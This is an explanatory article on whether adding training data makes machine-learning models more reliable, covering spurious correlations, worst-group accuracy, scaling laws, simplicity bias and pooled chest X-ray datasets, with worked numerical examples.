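# Does more training data make AI models more reliable?

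## What does the claim say, and what would count as better reliability?

Machine learning produces software by fitting a rule to examples instead of having a person write the rule. The developer starts with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a set of training examples, such as correctly labeled photographs. The training program runs the model on an example, computes a number called the loss that measures how wrong the output was, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this process, often millions of times. The finished model fits the training examples, and the developer hopes that the same rule will hold for new ones.

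Data scaling means increasing the amount of training data, as distinct from enlarging the model, using more computing power or changing the training method. It is a well-tried way to help a model learn a better rule, but whether it also makes the model reliable is disputed. Sceptics claim that adding data does not do so by itself, because the extra examples can lead the model to rely on features that do not matter for the task.

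### Core features and insignificant ones

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use to reach its answer. For a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, the bill and the feet are core features because they help identify the right answer even when conditions change. The scenery is an insignificant feature because a duck is a waterbird wherever it is photographed. But most people photograph ducks on ponds, so water and waterbirds tend to appear together in an ordinary collection of pictures. That link is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that answers "waterbird" whenever the picture contains a lake has learned a shortcut, a rule that uses the spurious correlation instead of the core features.

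Researchers have turned this example into a standard test called Waterbirds. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on image classification, describes four groups, one for each pairing of two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. The training set is badly unbalanced, with most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water. A classifier trained in the ordinary way tends to rely on the background and does poorly on the two rare combinations. *DDB* (2025) distinguishes core features, which causally determine the label, from insignificant features that correlate with it because of how the dataset was assembled, usually called "spurious features" in this literature. In one collection of celebrity portraits, for example, most of the blond people are women with long hair, so hair length predicts hair colour. Using either kind of feature lowers the loss, as long as it helps to predict the label in the training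 set.

A model can learn to recognise a feature without relying on it to make predictions. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a model whose training photographs included none of the rare combinations of bird and background got only 38.4% right in its worst group. But when the researchers removed the backgrounds from the test images, models trained on pictures with backgrounds predicted from the bird itself and reached close to 94% in their worst group. These models had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions when it was present. People often describe the features a model relies on as what it "pays attention to". This is different from the attention weights that a transformer (the design behind most language models) uses to combine parts of its input.

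### A weak claim and a strong one

The sceptical claim has a weak form, that more data is not enough to make a model reliable, and a strong form, that more data can make a model less reliable. People switch between the two, although establishing each would take quite different evidence.

To test the weak form, an experimenter would hold the model and training method fixed, add data in steps, and plot some measure of reliability against the amount of data. A curve that levels off below the required standard supports the claim. Logically, one such curve is enough, but it is easy to produce, because an experimenter could construct a dataset that would teach a model nothing useful at any size. The more interesting test uses the data that developers would actually collect next. It should also measure how much data is needed. If the error rate on ducks in car parks halves with every tenfold increase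 in data, more data is sufficient in principle, but reducing the error rate from 40% to about 1% would take more than a hundred thousand times as much.

The strong form needs a comparison in which adding data lowers a reliability measure by more than the measure would vary if the same model were trained twice. That would show that adding data did harm, but not why. Reliability could fall because the new examples are mislabeled, or because a small model has too little capacity for the extra material. To support the explanation that insignificant features are responsible, the experimenter also has to show that the model relied more heavily on such a feature as the data grew, for instance by changing the background and seeing the answer change.

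Both forms concern data alone, a condition that is hard to meet because developers seldom change one thing at a time. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the best-known demonstration that language models needed more data, compared DeepMind's model Gopher with a new one, Chinchilla, built with the same computing budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion, and more than four times as much data, 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a large range of tests. The team also switched to a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, kept a more precise copy of those parameters during training, and mixed its text sources in slightly different proportions. In a side experiment at 680 million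 parameters, the new optimiser set-up clearly outperformed the old one without extra data. These changes don't undermine the paper's argument about how to divide a fixed budget between size and data, but they do mean that the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

Comparisons across generations of models are even less controlled. A table in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and the small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters rises from about 1.7 to about 1,875. Any difference in reliability between the two models could come from the additional data, the smaller number of parameters, or something else.

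Cleaner comparisons also need care. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that researchers at Google got a better model when they replaced a collection of 300 million labelled images with one of nearly 3 billion and scaled nothing else. But the model trained on the larger collection was already better before training had covered 300 million images, when both models had seen the same number of images and neither had seen any twice. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from which images and labels the new collection held (it used about 30,000 categories, up from about 18,000), and only the rest can have come from the larger number of images.

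### Five things people mean by reliable

Most headline scores report average accuracy, the share of right answers over a whole test set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group within the test set, where the groups might be the four combinations of bird type and background. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives this as the standard definition. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), models that rely on spurious features typically score badly on the worst group, while models that rely on core features have more even scores. A wide gap between groups therefore suggests that a model relies on spurious features, though a group can also be hard for other reasons.

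The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer trains the same model on 10,000 bird photographs and then on 100,000, and tests both versions on the same 1,000 pictures, with these made-up results:

| Group | Test pictures | Right, 10,000 training photographs | Right, 100,000 training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 405 (90%) | 441 (98%) |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 405 (90%) | 441 (98%) |
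| Waterbird on land | 50 | 35 (70%) | 30 (60%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 875 (87.5%) | 932 (93.2%) |

Average accuracy rises by nearly six points even though worst-group accuracy drops by twenty, because the extra data removed 72 errors from the common groups and added only 15 to the rare ones. The average also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. If each group gets equal weight, the first version scores 77.5% and the second 74%, so the ranking flips although neither model has changed. The choice of weights matters for the real Waterbirds data, where the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* therefore weights the group scores by their shares in the training set when it reports an average.

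A change in the mix of groups is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. New cameras, new hospitals and new slang are other examples. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up under such a shift, or when somebody alters the inputs. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) warns that models with high average accuracy often do worse when the test data differ from the training data, and testing on similar data won't reveal this. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) defines a stricter measure called "robust error", which counts the worst result for each input across every value the spurious feature could have. For the bird program, this means placing the same duck in front of every background and counting a failure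 if any of them produces a wrong answer. A model that uses only core features has a robust error equal to its ordinary error, because changing the background doesn't change its output.

Consistency is a separate measure of whether a system gives the same answer when somebody repeats the question, or whether two models agree when they differ only in the random starting point of their training. It is worth having, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always labels ducks on grass as landbirds.

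A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated model may still be wrong often, but users can judge from its confidence when to check an answer, and many of them will find that more valuable than accuracy. An average can hide poor calibration on some kinds of input, just as it can hide poor accuracy. If the second model in the table attached 93% confidence to every answer, it would look almost perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 pictures, but it would be far too confident about landbirds on water, where it is right 40% of the time.

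A finding about one of these measures does not carry over to the others without further evidence. The case for data scaling was based almost entirely on average performance.

### Why people expected data to be enough

Banko and Brill (2001), two researchers at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker and wondered whether to work on cleverer algorithms or gather more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they studied the problem of choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". The examples didn't need labelling by hand, since any well-edited text already contains the right choice. They assembled a billion words, a thousand times the largest collection previously applied to the problem, and trained four simple learning methods on growing portions of it. Each tenfold increase in data improved accuracy by about the same amount,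 and none of the methods had stopped improving by the end. The test text came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which was kept out of the training set, so the gains held on a source the models had never seen. That counts in favour of the view that more data makes models more reliable.

The same paper also reports an early case in which more data made a model worse. Hand-labelled text is scarce for most tasks, so Banko and Brill tried letting the machine label its own. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, ran them over the rest of the text, and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy started at 96.2%, rose to 97.2% with labels from an additional 100 million words, and fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they kept every machine label, accuracy fell to 76.0%. Banko and Brill suspected that bias in the automatically gathered examples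 had eventually outweighed the benefit of more data. The measure is average accuracy, though, and the experiment gives no evidence that the classifiers had shifted to an insignificant feature.

The optimistic reading prevailed that decade. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) drew on Google's experience with speech recognition and machine translation to argue that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. Its main example was a trillion-word collection of unfiltered web text, whose size made up for its misspellings and broken sentences. The paper also gave a reason to expect improvement on rare cases as well as on average. Much of the web consists of events that are individually rare but collectively frequent, so discarding the rare ones is nearly always a mistake. On this view, the remedy for the duck in the car park is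 a collection large enough to contain plenty of ducks in car parks. The argument is good, but it leaves open how much weight a model will give to those ducks when a thousand times as many are on ponds.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, extended the argument to images. They used 300 million pictures for pretraining (the first, large-scale round of training on general data) when the usual collection held about one million. Although roughly a fifth of the labels were wrong, performance still grew with the logarithm of the data, and accuracy on the standard ImageNet test rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. The benefit depended on the model. On a test of finding objects in pictures, a 50-layer network gained 1.87 points from the large collection and a 152-layer network gained 3. A later review, *On The State of Data In Computer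 Vision* (2021), found the same bottleneck in all the work it surveyed. It concluded that massive datasets unequivocally help if the pretraining task is similar to the target task. Much of what people worry about when they ask whether a model is reliable falls outside that condition.

### What the scaling law predicts

Language-model researchers later turned the regularity into a formula. A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a model's error from its data, its size or its computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models and fitted this expression to their results:

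L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, here a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

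Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked those constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 245 of the original data points from a published chart, set aside five outliers, and found that the reported equation fitted the rest poorly. One cause was rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28 when the underlying value was 0.2849, and with exponents that small the difference matters. The other was a fitting program that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The corrected equation recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, whereas their published equation had implied about 70.

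The table below keeps the model at 10 billion parameters and increases the data tenfold, twice. With the re-estimated constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658), the size penalty stays at 0.160. The data penalty starts at 0.458, and each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.43, so it falls to 0.197 and then to 0.085. The last column adds E and the two penalties, and the middle column gives the same sum with the unrounded original constants.

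| Training tokens | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.440 | 2.436 |
| 100 billion | 2.160 | 2.175 |
| 1 trillion | 2.015 | 2.063 |

In this formula, more data always lowers the loss, but each extra token lowers it by less than the one before. On the re-estimated figures, the first 90 billion extra tokens lower the loss by 0.261, and the next 900 billion lower it by 0.112. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean) rises from 8.8% to 11.4% and then to 12.7%. Even unlimited data would only bring the loss down to 1.978, because the size penalty remains.

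The last row may be inaccurate. The original experiments stopped at about 500 billion tokens, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the runs it was derived from well but predicts much larger ones poorly. The constants also depend on the training text. When *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the equation to a different web collection, both exponents were 0.353.

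A larger limitation for reliability is that L is an average over every token in text that resembles the training text. L doesn't separate that text into groups, so it can fall while the model gets worse on some kinds of passage, just as the bird program's average improved while it did worse on the rare pictures. L also doesn't measure how the model handles distribution shift. Most of the field shares this focus. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that loss on training or held-out data was the most common measure.

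The formula also doesn't show which features bring the loss down, and recent theory helps explain why. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics of the text to predict how fast loss falls as data increases: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched experiments with small models on two text collections. In this account, noise hides faint correlations in a small sample. Quadrupling the text halves the noise, so a model can begin to use correlations between tokens further apart. The calculation takes into account only how strong a correlation is, not whether it reflects something relevant to the right answer or an accident of the collection.

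## Why can more of the same data strengthen reliance on the wrong feature?

A training procedure that selects features by the strength of their correlations tends to settle on the strongest correlation in its data, and a larger sample makes that correlation easier to identify. If it involves a feature irrelevant to the task, more examples from the same source make the procedure more likely to choose the wrong feature. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this happens in a learner simple enough to work out by hand.

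### A learner with two features

Suppose a program can sort bird photographs by either of two features. The core feature, the shape of the bill, agrees with the label in 80% of the training photographs (some birds face away from the camera). The spurious feature, the background, agrees in 90%. Given the label, the two features are independent, so the bill is hidden equally often against each background. The program counts how often each feature agrees with the label in its sample, then uses the one that agrees more often for all its predictions.

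In any one photograph, the scenery is right and the bill wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Otherwise the two features score the same. The scenery's lead therefore averages 0.10 per photograph, with a variance of 0.18 + 0.08 − 0.10² = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over n photographs, the average lead still has an expected value of 0.10, but its standard deviation shrinks to 0.5/√n. By the normal approximation, the scenery comes out ahead with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.10 ÷ (0.5/√n) = 0.2√n. For 25 photographs, 0.2√n is 1, so the scenery comes out ahead with probability 84%.

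A learner that picks the scenery gets 90% right on similar photographs and 50% where the scenery has become random. A learner that picks the bill gets 80% in both places. Weighting these by the probability of each choice gives the expected accuracy:

| Training photographs | Chance of picking the scenery | Accuracy on similar photographs | Accuracy where scenery is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 88.4% | 54.8% |
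| 100 | 98% | 89.8% | 50.7% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

This is a small example of the strong form of the sceptical claim, and a developer who tests only on similar photographs will see only improvement. The extra harm is modest, though, since the first 25 photographs do most of the damage and the next 375 lower the score by less than five points. The learner trained on the small sample does better only because it sometimes picks the right feature by luck.

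A learner that could use both features would make the same predictions here as one that used only the scenery. If the two labels are equally common, the best way to combine independent clues is to add their log-odds. The scenery counts for ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and the bill for ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4, so the scenery decides the prediction whenever the two disagree.

Now suppose the developer adds photographs from a second source, where the bill still agrees with the label 80% of the time but the scenery is random. If the second source supplies a share q of the data, the scenery agrees with the label in 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.9 − 0.4q of all cases. This drops below 80% once q passes 25%, and the learner switches to the bill. Near that threshold, it needs a lot of data to make the switch reliably. When q is 30%, it relies on the bill about 64% of the time with 100 photographs and almost always with 10,000.

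So volume makes the learner surer of whichever feature the mix favours. Because the threshold is a proportion, a developer with 300 original photographs needs just over 100 new ones, while a developer with 3 million needs just over a million. (Real sources rarely differ in only one respect, and pooling them can create new correlations.)

### Why a biased sample stays biased as it grows

Opinion polls have the same problem, and an identity associated with the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives its size:

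sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that ends up in the sample, σ is the standard deviation, across the population, of whatever the pollster is measuring, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between the quantity and being in the sample, divided by f. Being in the sample is a yes-or-no variable with standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

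Suppose half of a town's million adults support a new tram line. If 6% of supporters and 4% of opponents answer a poll, the pollster gets 50,000 replies and finds 60% support, ten points too high. In the formula, f is 0.05, σ is 0.5 and ρ is only 0.046, a weak correlation. A random sample of 25 people has a typical error of 0.5/√25, also ten points, so the 50,000 replies are about as informative as 25 random ones. The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be under half a point. If a second mailing doubles both response rates, the pollster gets 100,000 replies with the same ten-point error and a narrower margin.

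The scenery agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs in the bird program's collection but in only 50% of those it will later be used on, so the collection overstates the agreement by 40 points. By the same calculation, the developer would learn more about how useful scenery is from two random photographs taken where the program will be used than from the whole collection. Adding more photographs from the same source would not change this.

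The identity applies to averages, and a neural network computes something far more complicated, so the identity can't give a model's error rate. It does show why a bigger sample, the usual way to reduce noise in an estimate, has no effect on errors caused by how the sample was put together.

### A cancer marker and its companion

In cancer pathology, for example, doctors use biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, to choose treatments, and developers hope AI can predict them from microscope images without a separate molecular test. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reported in March 2026 that a research team had analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers to find out what such systems rely on.

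One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the cancer-associated gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which errors build up in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore score well on BRAF by recognising tumours that look like MSI tumours. The team tested for this by looking within subgroups, for example only at MSI-positive tumours, and found that accuracy fell substantially. Every tumour in that subgroup has MSI, so the model can't use signs of MSI to tell which ones have the BRAF mutation.

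A subgroup can be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, but a second comparison also suggests that the models used them. For some prediction tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gave around 75%. Most of the models' apparent skill could therefore have come from tumour grade, a much simpler feature than the biomarker's own signal.

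The study compared types of model and groups of patients but did not vary the amount of training data, so it is good evidence that shortcuts exist in this field but doesn't show that more slides made them worse. The two-feature learner still gives some idea of what more slides would do. BRAF and MSI are linked in the tumours themselves, so another 8,000 samples from similar patients would confirm the link. Kim Branson, a co-author at the drug company GSK, draws the related conclusion in the University of Warwick release that progress depends on stricter evaluation and not necessarily on bigger models.

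### Easy features and hard ones

In the worked example, the model relied on the scenery because the scenery was the better predictor. Real networks can also rely on the wrong feature when it predicts worse than the core feature, if it is easier to learn. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple rule among those that fit the data reasonably well.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned the idea into a calculation. They borrowed the principle of minimum description length, under which the best rule for a dataset is the one that lets somebody write down all the labels in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed to write down the rule itself. Leaving out the part that is the same for every rule, the cost is:

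total bits = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits wasted per label

A rule has to be described only once, but a rule that predicts badly wastes bits on every example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three rules. A background rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label. A rule based on the bird takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per label. An elaborate rule, which also uses faint traces of where each picture came from, takes 10,000 bits and wastes none.

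| Examples | Background rule | Bird rule | Elaborate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | **3,000** | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 21,000 | **10,000** |

The background rule wins up to 4,500 examples, the bird rule from there to 90,000, and the elaborate rule after that. The elaborate rule may fail on pictures taken in new places. On this account, more data first removes one kind of unreliability and later causes another. Marty and colleagues call the middle range a robustness window.

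The researchers tested the theory by training networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5, with the digit's shape as the core feature. They also gave each digit a colour that correlated with the answer, and added a watermark, a small pattern in the last column of pixels, from a bank of patterns that differed between groups of pictures. They trained new networks on datasets of different sizes. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it among the test pictures and recorded how much accuracy dropped.

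Networks that could use either colour or shape relied on colour when the dataset was small and on shape when it was larger. When the choice was between shape and watermarks, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate dataset size and then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Making colour a poorer predictor caused the networks to switch to shape at a smaller dataset size, as the theory requires, and using more watermarks caused them to switch away from shape at a larger one.

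The watermark experiment directly supports the strong form, because the researchers measured reliance on an insignificant feature and found that it grew with the data. However, the experiment used only digits with planted features. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, whereas the networks blended them and shifted gradually. It offers little practical guidance so far, since a developer with a million photographs cannot tell whether the dataset has yet to reach the window or has already passed it.

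Simplicity bias can also stop a network from learning a core feature at all. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) explain that features appear and disappear somewhat randomly during training, and those that reduce the error tend to stay. Once one feature has reduced the error, another that carries the same information can reduce it little further, so the network may never learn it.

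Their main argument is a small geometrical example that assumes unlimited data. Two positive clusters of points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at +1 and −1, and two negative clusters lie on the vertical axis, also at +1 and −1. No straight line separates the positives from the negatives. The best available line misclassifies the rarest cluster and uses only one coordinate to classify the other three. A network biased toward sparse solutions will learn that coordinate and ignore the other, even though it needs both to do well on some parts of its training data. The proportions of the clusters determine which coordinate the network learns, so adding more data in the same proportions won't make it learn the other.

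Some of the core information usually survives, but how much depends on the task. In the Waterbirds experiments described earlier, networks that relied on the background had still learned to recognise the birds. Yang and colleagues cite a test that combines MNIST digits with CIFAR photographs, where more was lost. Networks trained on data with a 99% spurious correlation reached 81% accuracy on balanced data after researchers refitted their final layer, while networks trained on balanced data from the start reached 90%. On a similar test with pictures of clothing, the gap was only three points, 94% against 97%.

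### Features that predict nothing

All the mechanisms so far work only if the wrong feature carries information about the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also learn features that have no correlation with the label.

This can happen because of how ReLU neurons, a common kind of artificial neuron, learn. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes the sum on; otherwise it outputs zero. During training, an example changes the neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it. Because the weights start out random, each neuron responds a little more to one class than to the other, and training widens the difference. Suppose a neuron is active for 90% of waterbird pictures and 10% of landbird pictures, and every picture contains some haze, with an average strength of 0.5 in both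 classes. The waterbird pictures push the neuron's weight on haze up by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the landbird pictures push it down by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The neuron ends up responding to haze, although haze is unrelated to the type of bird. In a purely linear network, the two pushes would be equal and cancel out.

This does no harm as long as the haze stays the same. But the neuron adds the haze and bill signals together and fires only if the sum is above zero. If the model is used on photographs much clearer than those it was trained on, the sum can fall below zero, and the neuron then passes on no information about the bill either.

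Zhang and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks in an idealised setting where the core features alone are enough for perfect classification. Error on familiar data falls to almost zero, but error under distribution shift stays large. The network trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step, so a shortage of data can't be the cause. The proof supports the weaker claim that more of the same data leaves the problem in place, but it doesn't show that contamination gets worse as a dataset grows.

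It is less certain whether this explains failures in large networks. In the main experiment, the researchers took robust image models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and trained a new network of the same design to copy the original's internal representation of each picture. They used six original models and eight tests of distribution shift. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data. On the distribution-shift tests based on the ImageNet collection, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the originals, and they did worse on wildlife-camera pictures and on a test that mixes photographs with drawings.

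The researchers argue that spurious correlations in the representation would have hurt both the original and the copy, so something else must be the cause. That is reasonable, but another possible explanation is that a copy that matches the original on one set of pictures has no particular reason to match it on others. In a smaller, more direct experiment, the team put a border with red pixels around CIFAR-10 photographs. The red was uncorrelated with the label, yet the features that a deep network learned showed clear differences in colour.

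### How more data helps a model find core features

The two-feature example had only one core feature, but a real photograph contains many, and some are hard to learn from a small sample. Suppose that with enough data the bird program also learns to recognise feet, which agree with the label 80% of the time, independently of the bill and the scenery. Bill and feet together now count for 2.8 in log-odds, more than the scenery's 2.2. A program that combines all three clues gets 92.8% right on similar photographs, and where the scenery is random its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The program now relies much less on the scenery, even though the new data came from the same source and the spurious correlation is just as strong.

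The outcome depends on whether extra data reveals further core features before it entrenches the shortcut. For text, the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues holds that more data makes faint correlations detectable above the noise, and it predicts how fast this happens. The noise shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training tokens, and the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as 1/n^β, where β is a property of the text. The distance over which a model can use earlier tokens therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, four times as much text would double that distance.

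A model that can use more distant words can replace a shortcut with the correct rule. In "The keys to the cabinet by the window were missing", the verb is plural because of "keys", seven words earlier. A model that can use only the last few words must rely on "window", and matching the verb to the nearest noun works often enough to be worth learning. With more text, the model can use the subject instead. Cagnetta and colleagues found good support for the idea that each distance has its own data threshold. When they rescaled the amount of data by the predicted threshold, the learning curves for different context lengths fell roughly onto a single curve. Their experiments measured loss, not which words the models relied on, so the link to shortcuts is an inference.

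More data also moves networks away from memorising. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic trained a tiny network to compress 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Each number was a separate feature and was zero in 99.9% of examples. With a small training set, the network in effect memorised the examples, representing each one as a corner of a polygon. With thousands of examples, it instead represented five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

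Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, looked for what determines when networks switch to learning general features. They did so once the dataset contained each feature about ten times, though the pattern was less clear in networks with more than two internal dimensions. If anything like that holds for real photographs, a network would need about a million pictures to learn a feature that appears once in every 100,000. The examples containing the feature have to differ from one another, however. In another of Jermyn's tests, a single item repeated five times among 30,000 examples took the place of one of the five general features.

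This is a real benefit of data scaling, but it doesn't separate core features from insignificant ones. The toy data had no labels or misleading backgrounds, and a feature counted as general just because it recurred. By that standard, ponds would count as general too, because they also recur.

### Double descent: a temporary rise in error

As the toy network moved from memorising to generalising, its error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern researchers call double descent. Double descent has a different cause and outlook from the harm that shortcuts do, though the two are easy to confuse.

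Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace the effect to a simple linear classifier in 1989. The error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the model's capacity, which for that classifier is the number of measurements per example. At that point the model can only just fit every example exactly, so a little noise in any one of them can change its parameters greatly. With fewer examples, many exact fits exist and training can find one with small parameters, while with more examples the noise averages out. The peak can appear even when the model can represent the best possible rule and nothing in the data is misleading. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, can remove the peak if carefully tuned.

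The survey also describes "dipping", in which performance gets worse beyond some amount of data and never recovers. Dipping requires a model that cannot represent the right rule and a training objective that differs from the measure of success. In the last column of the bird table, accuracy similarly falls towards 50% and stays there, because the learner is trained on one kind of photograph and scored on another. Loog and Viering suggest that some failures of transfer between datasets can be understood in the same way.

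A developer can tell double descent from a shortcut because double descent shows up in ordinary test scores and goes away with more data, while a shortcut can leave those scores excellent and remains no matter how much data is added from the same source. Double descent may also be rare in practice. Loog and Viering report early findings from a database of learning curves for 20 classification methods on 246 datasets, in which its peaks in error did not seem to occur very often. But standard learning curves measure error on data like the training data, so the database can't show how often more data lowers accuracy after conditions change.

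## What happens when the added data comes from a different source?

A hospital that runs out of its own X-rays usually gets more from another hospital, so its dataset changes in make-up as it grows. In the bird example, photographs from a second source helped because their scenery was random. But pooling two sources can also create a spurious correlation that neither contains. Developers combine web image collections and language-model training sets in much the same way, but some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, because researchers know which hospital each record came from.

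### How pooling creates a correlation

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC and NIH, and the share of images in each that show pneumonia. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Collection | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 243,000 | about 16,600 | 6.82% |
| NIH | 113,000 | about 1,500 | 1.31% |
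| Pooled | 356,000 | about 18,100 | 5.07% |

Each hospital's scanners and procedures leave traces in its images. Within MIMIC or NIH alone, every image carries the same hospital's traces, so they can't help a model tell sick patients from healthy ones. In the pooled collection, the traces differ between images and correlate with pneumonia. MIMIC supplies 92% of the images with pneumonia and 67% of those without it. The odds of pneumonia are 0.073 to 1 in MIMIC and 0.013 to 1 in NIH, so knowing only the hospital changes the odds about 5.5-fold.

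Suppose a certain shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 30 at either hospital (the number is invented). A model that also uses the hospital to make its prediction will give a patient with this shadow a 69% chance of pneumonia if the image comes from MIMIC, but only 28% if it comes from NIH. If the model reports pneumonia whenever the chance is above 50%, it will miss every NIH patient whose only sign is the shadow. A model trained on MIMIC alone would catch these patients because it has not learned to lower its estimate for NIH images.

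But the pooled model is better calibrated, and it makes fewer mistakes overall as long as each hospital's pneumonia rate stays the same. As with the bird photographs, average accuracy could therefore rise while accuracy falls for the worst group, which here is the sick NIH patients.

### The chest X-ray experiments

Compton and colleagues tested how often pooling does this kind of harm. They treated four public X-ray collections (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) as four hospitals and used nine labels, most of them single diseases. For each label, they trained one image network on one hospital's X-rays and another of the same design on those X-rays plus a second hospital's, repeating each set-up with three random seeds. They tested both versions on four groups of patients, the sick and the healthy at each of the two hospitals. With 12 ways to choose a first and a second hospital, the nine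 labels gave 108 comparisons.

Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. This is a high rate given that half of the test groups came from that hospital. Training data that looks more like the test data should normally help.

The pooled datasets were also larger, so the team repeated the comparison after cutting each one down to the size of the original hospital's dataset. Worst-group accuracy now fell in 51% of settings. The larger size had therefore offset some of the harm from mixing sources.

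To test whether the models were using the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers regrouped the test patients. If pneumonia is more common in MIMIC than in NIH, a model that predicts from the hospital alone will be right about sick MIMIC patients and healthy NIH patients (the "shortcut group") and wrong about healthy MIMIC patients and sick NIH patients (the "leftover group"). A model that comes to rely more on the hospital should therefore become more accurate on the shortcut group and less accurate on the leftover group. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy had fallen.

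Pooling also changes the overall share of sick patients, which could lower accuracy without any shortcut, but this is a poor explanation for those 37 cases. Adding NIH data to MIMIC might make a model predict pneumonia less often at both hospitals. That would make it more accurate on healthy MIMIC patients, who make up nearly all of the leftover group.

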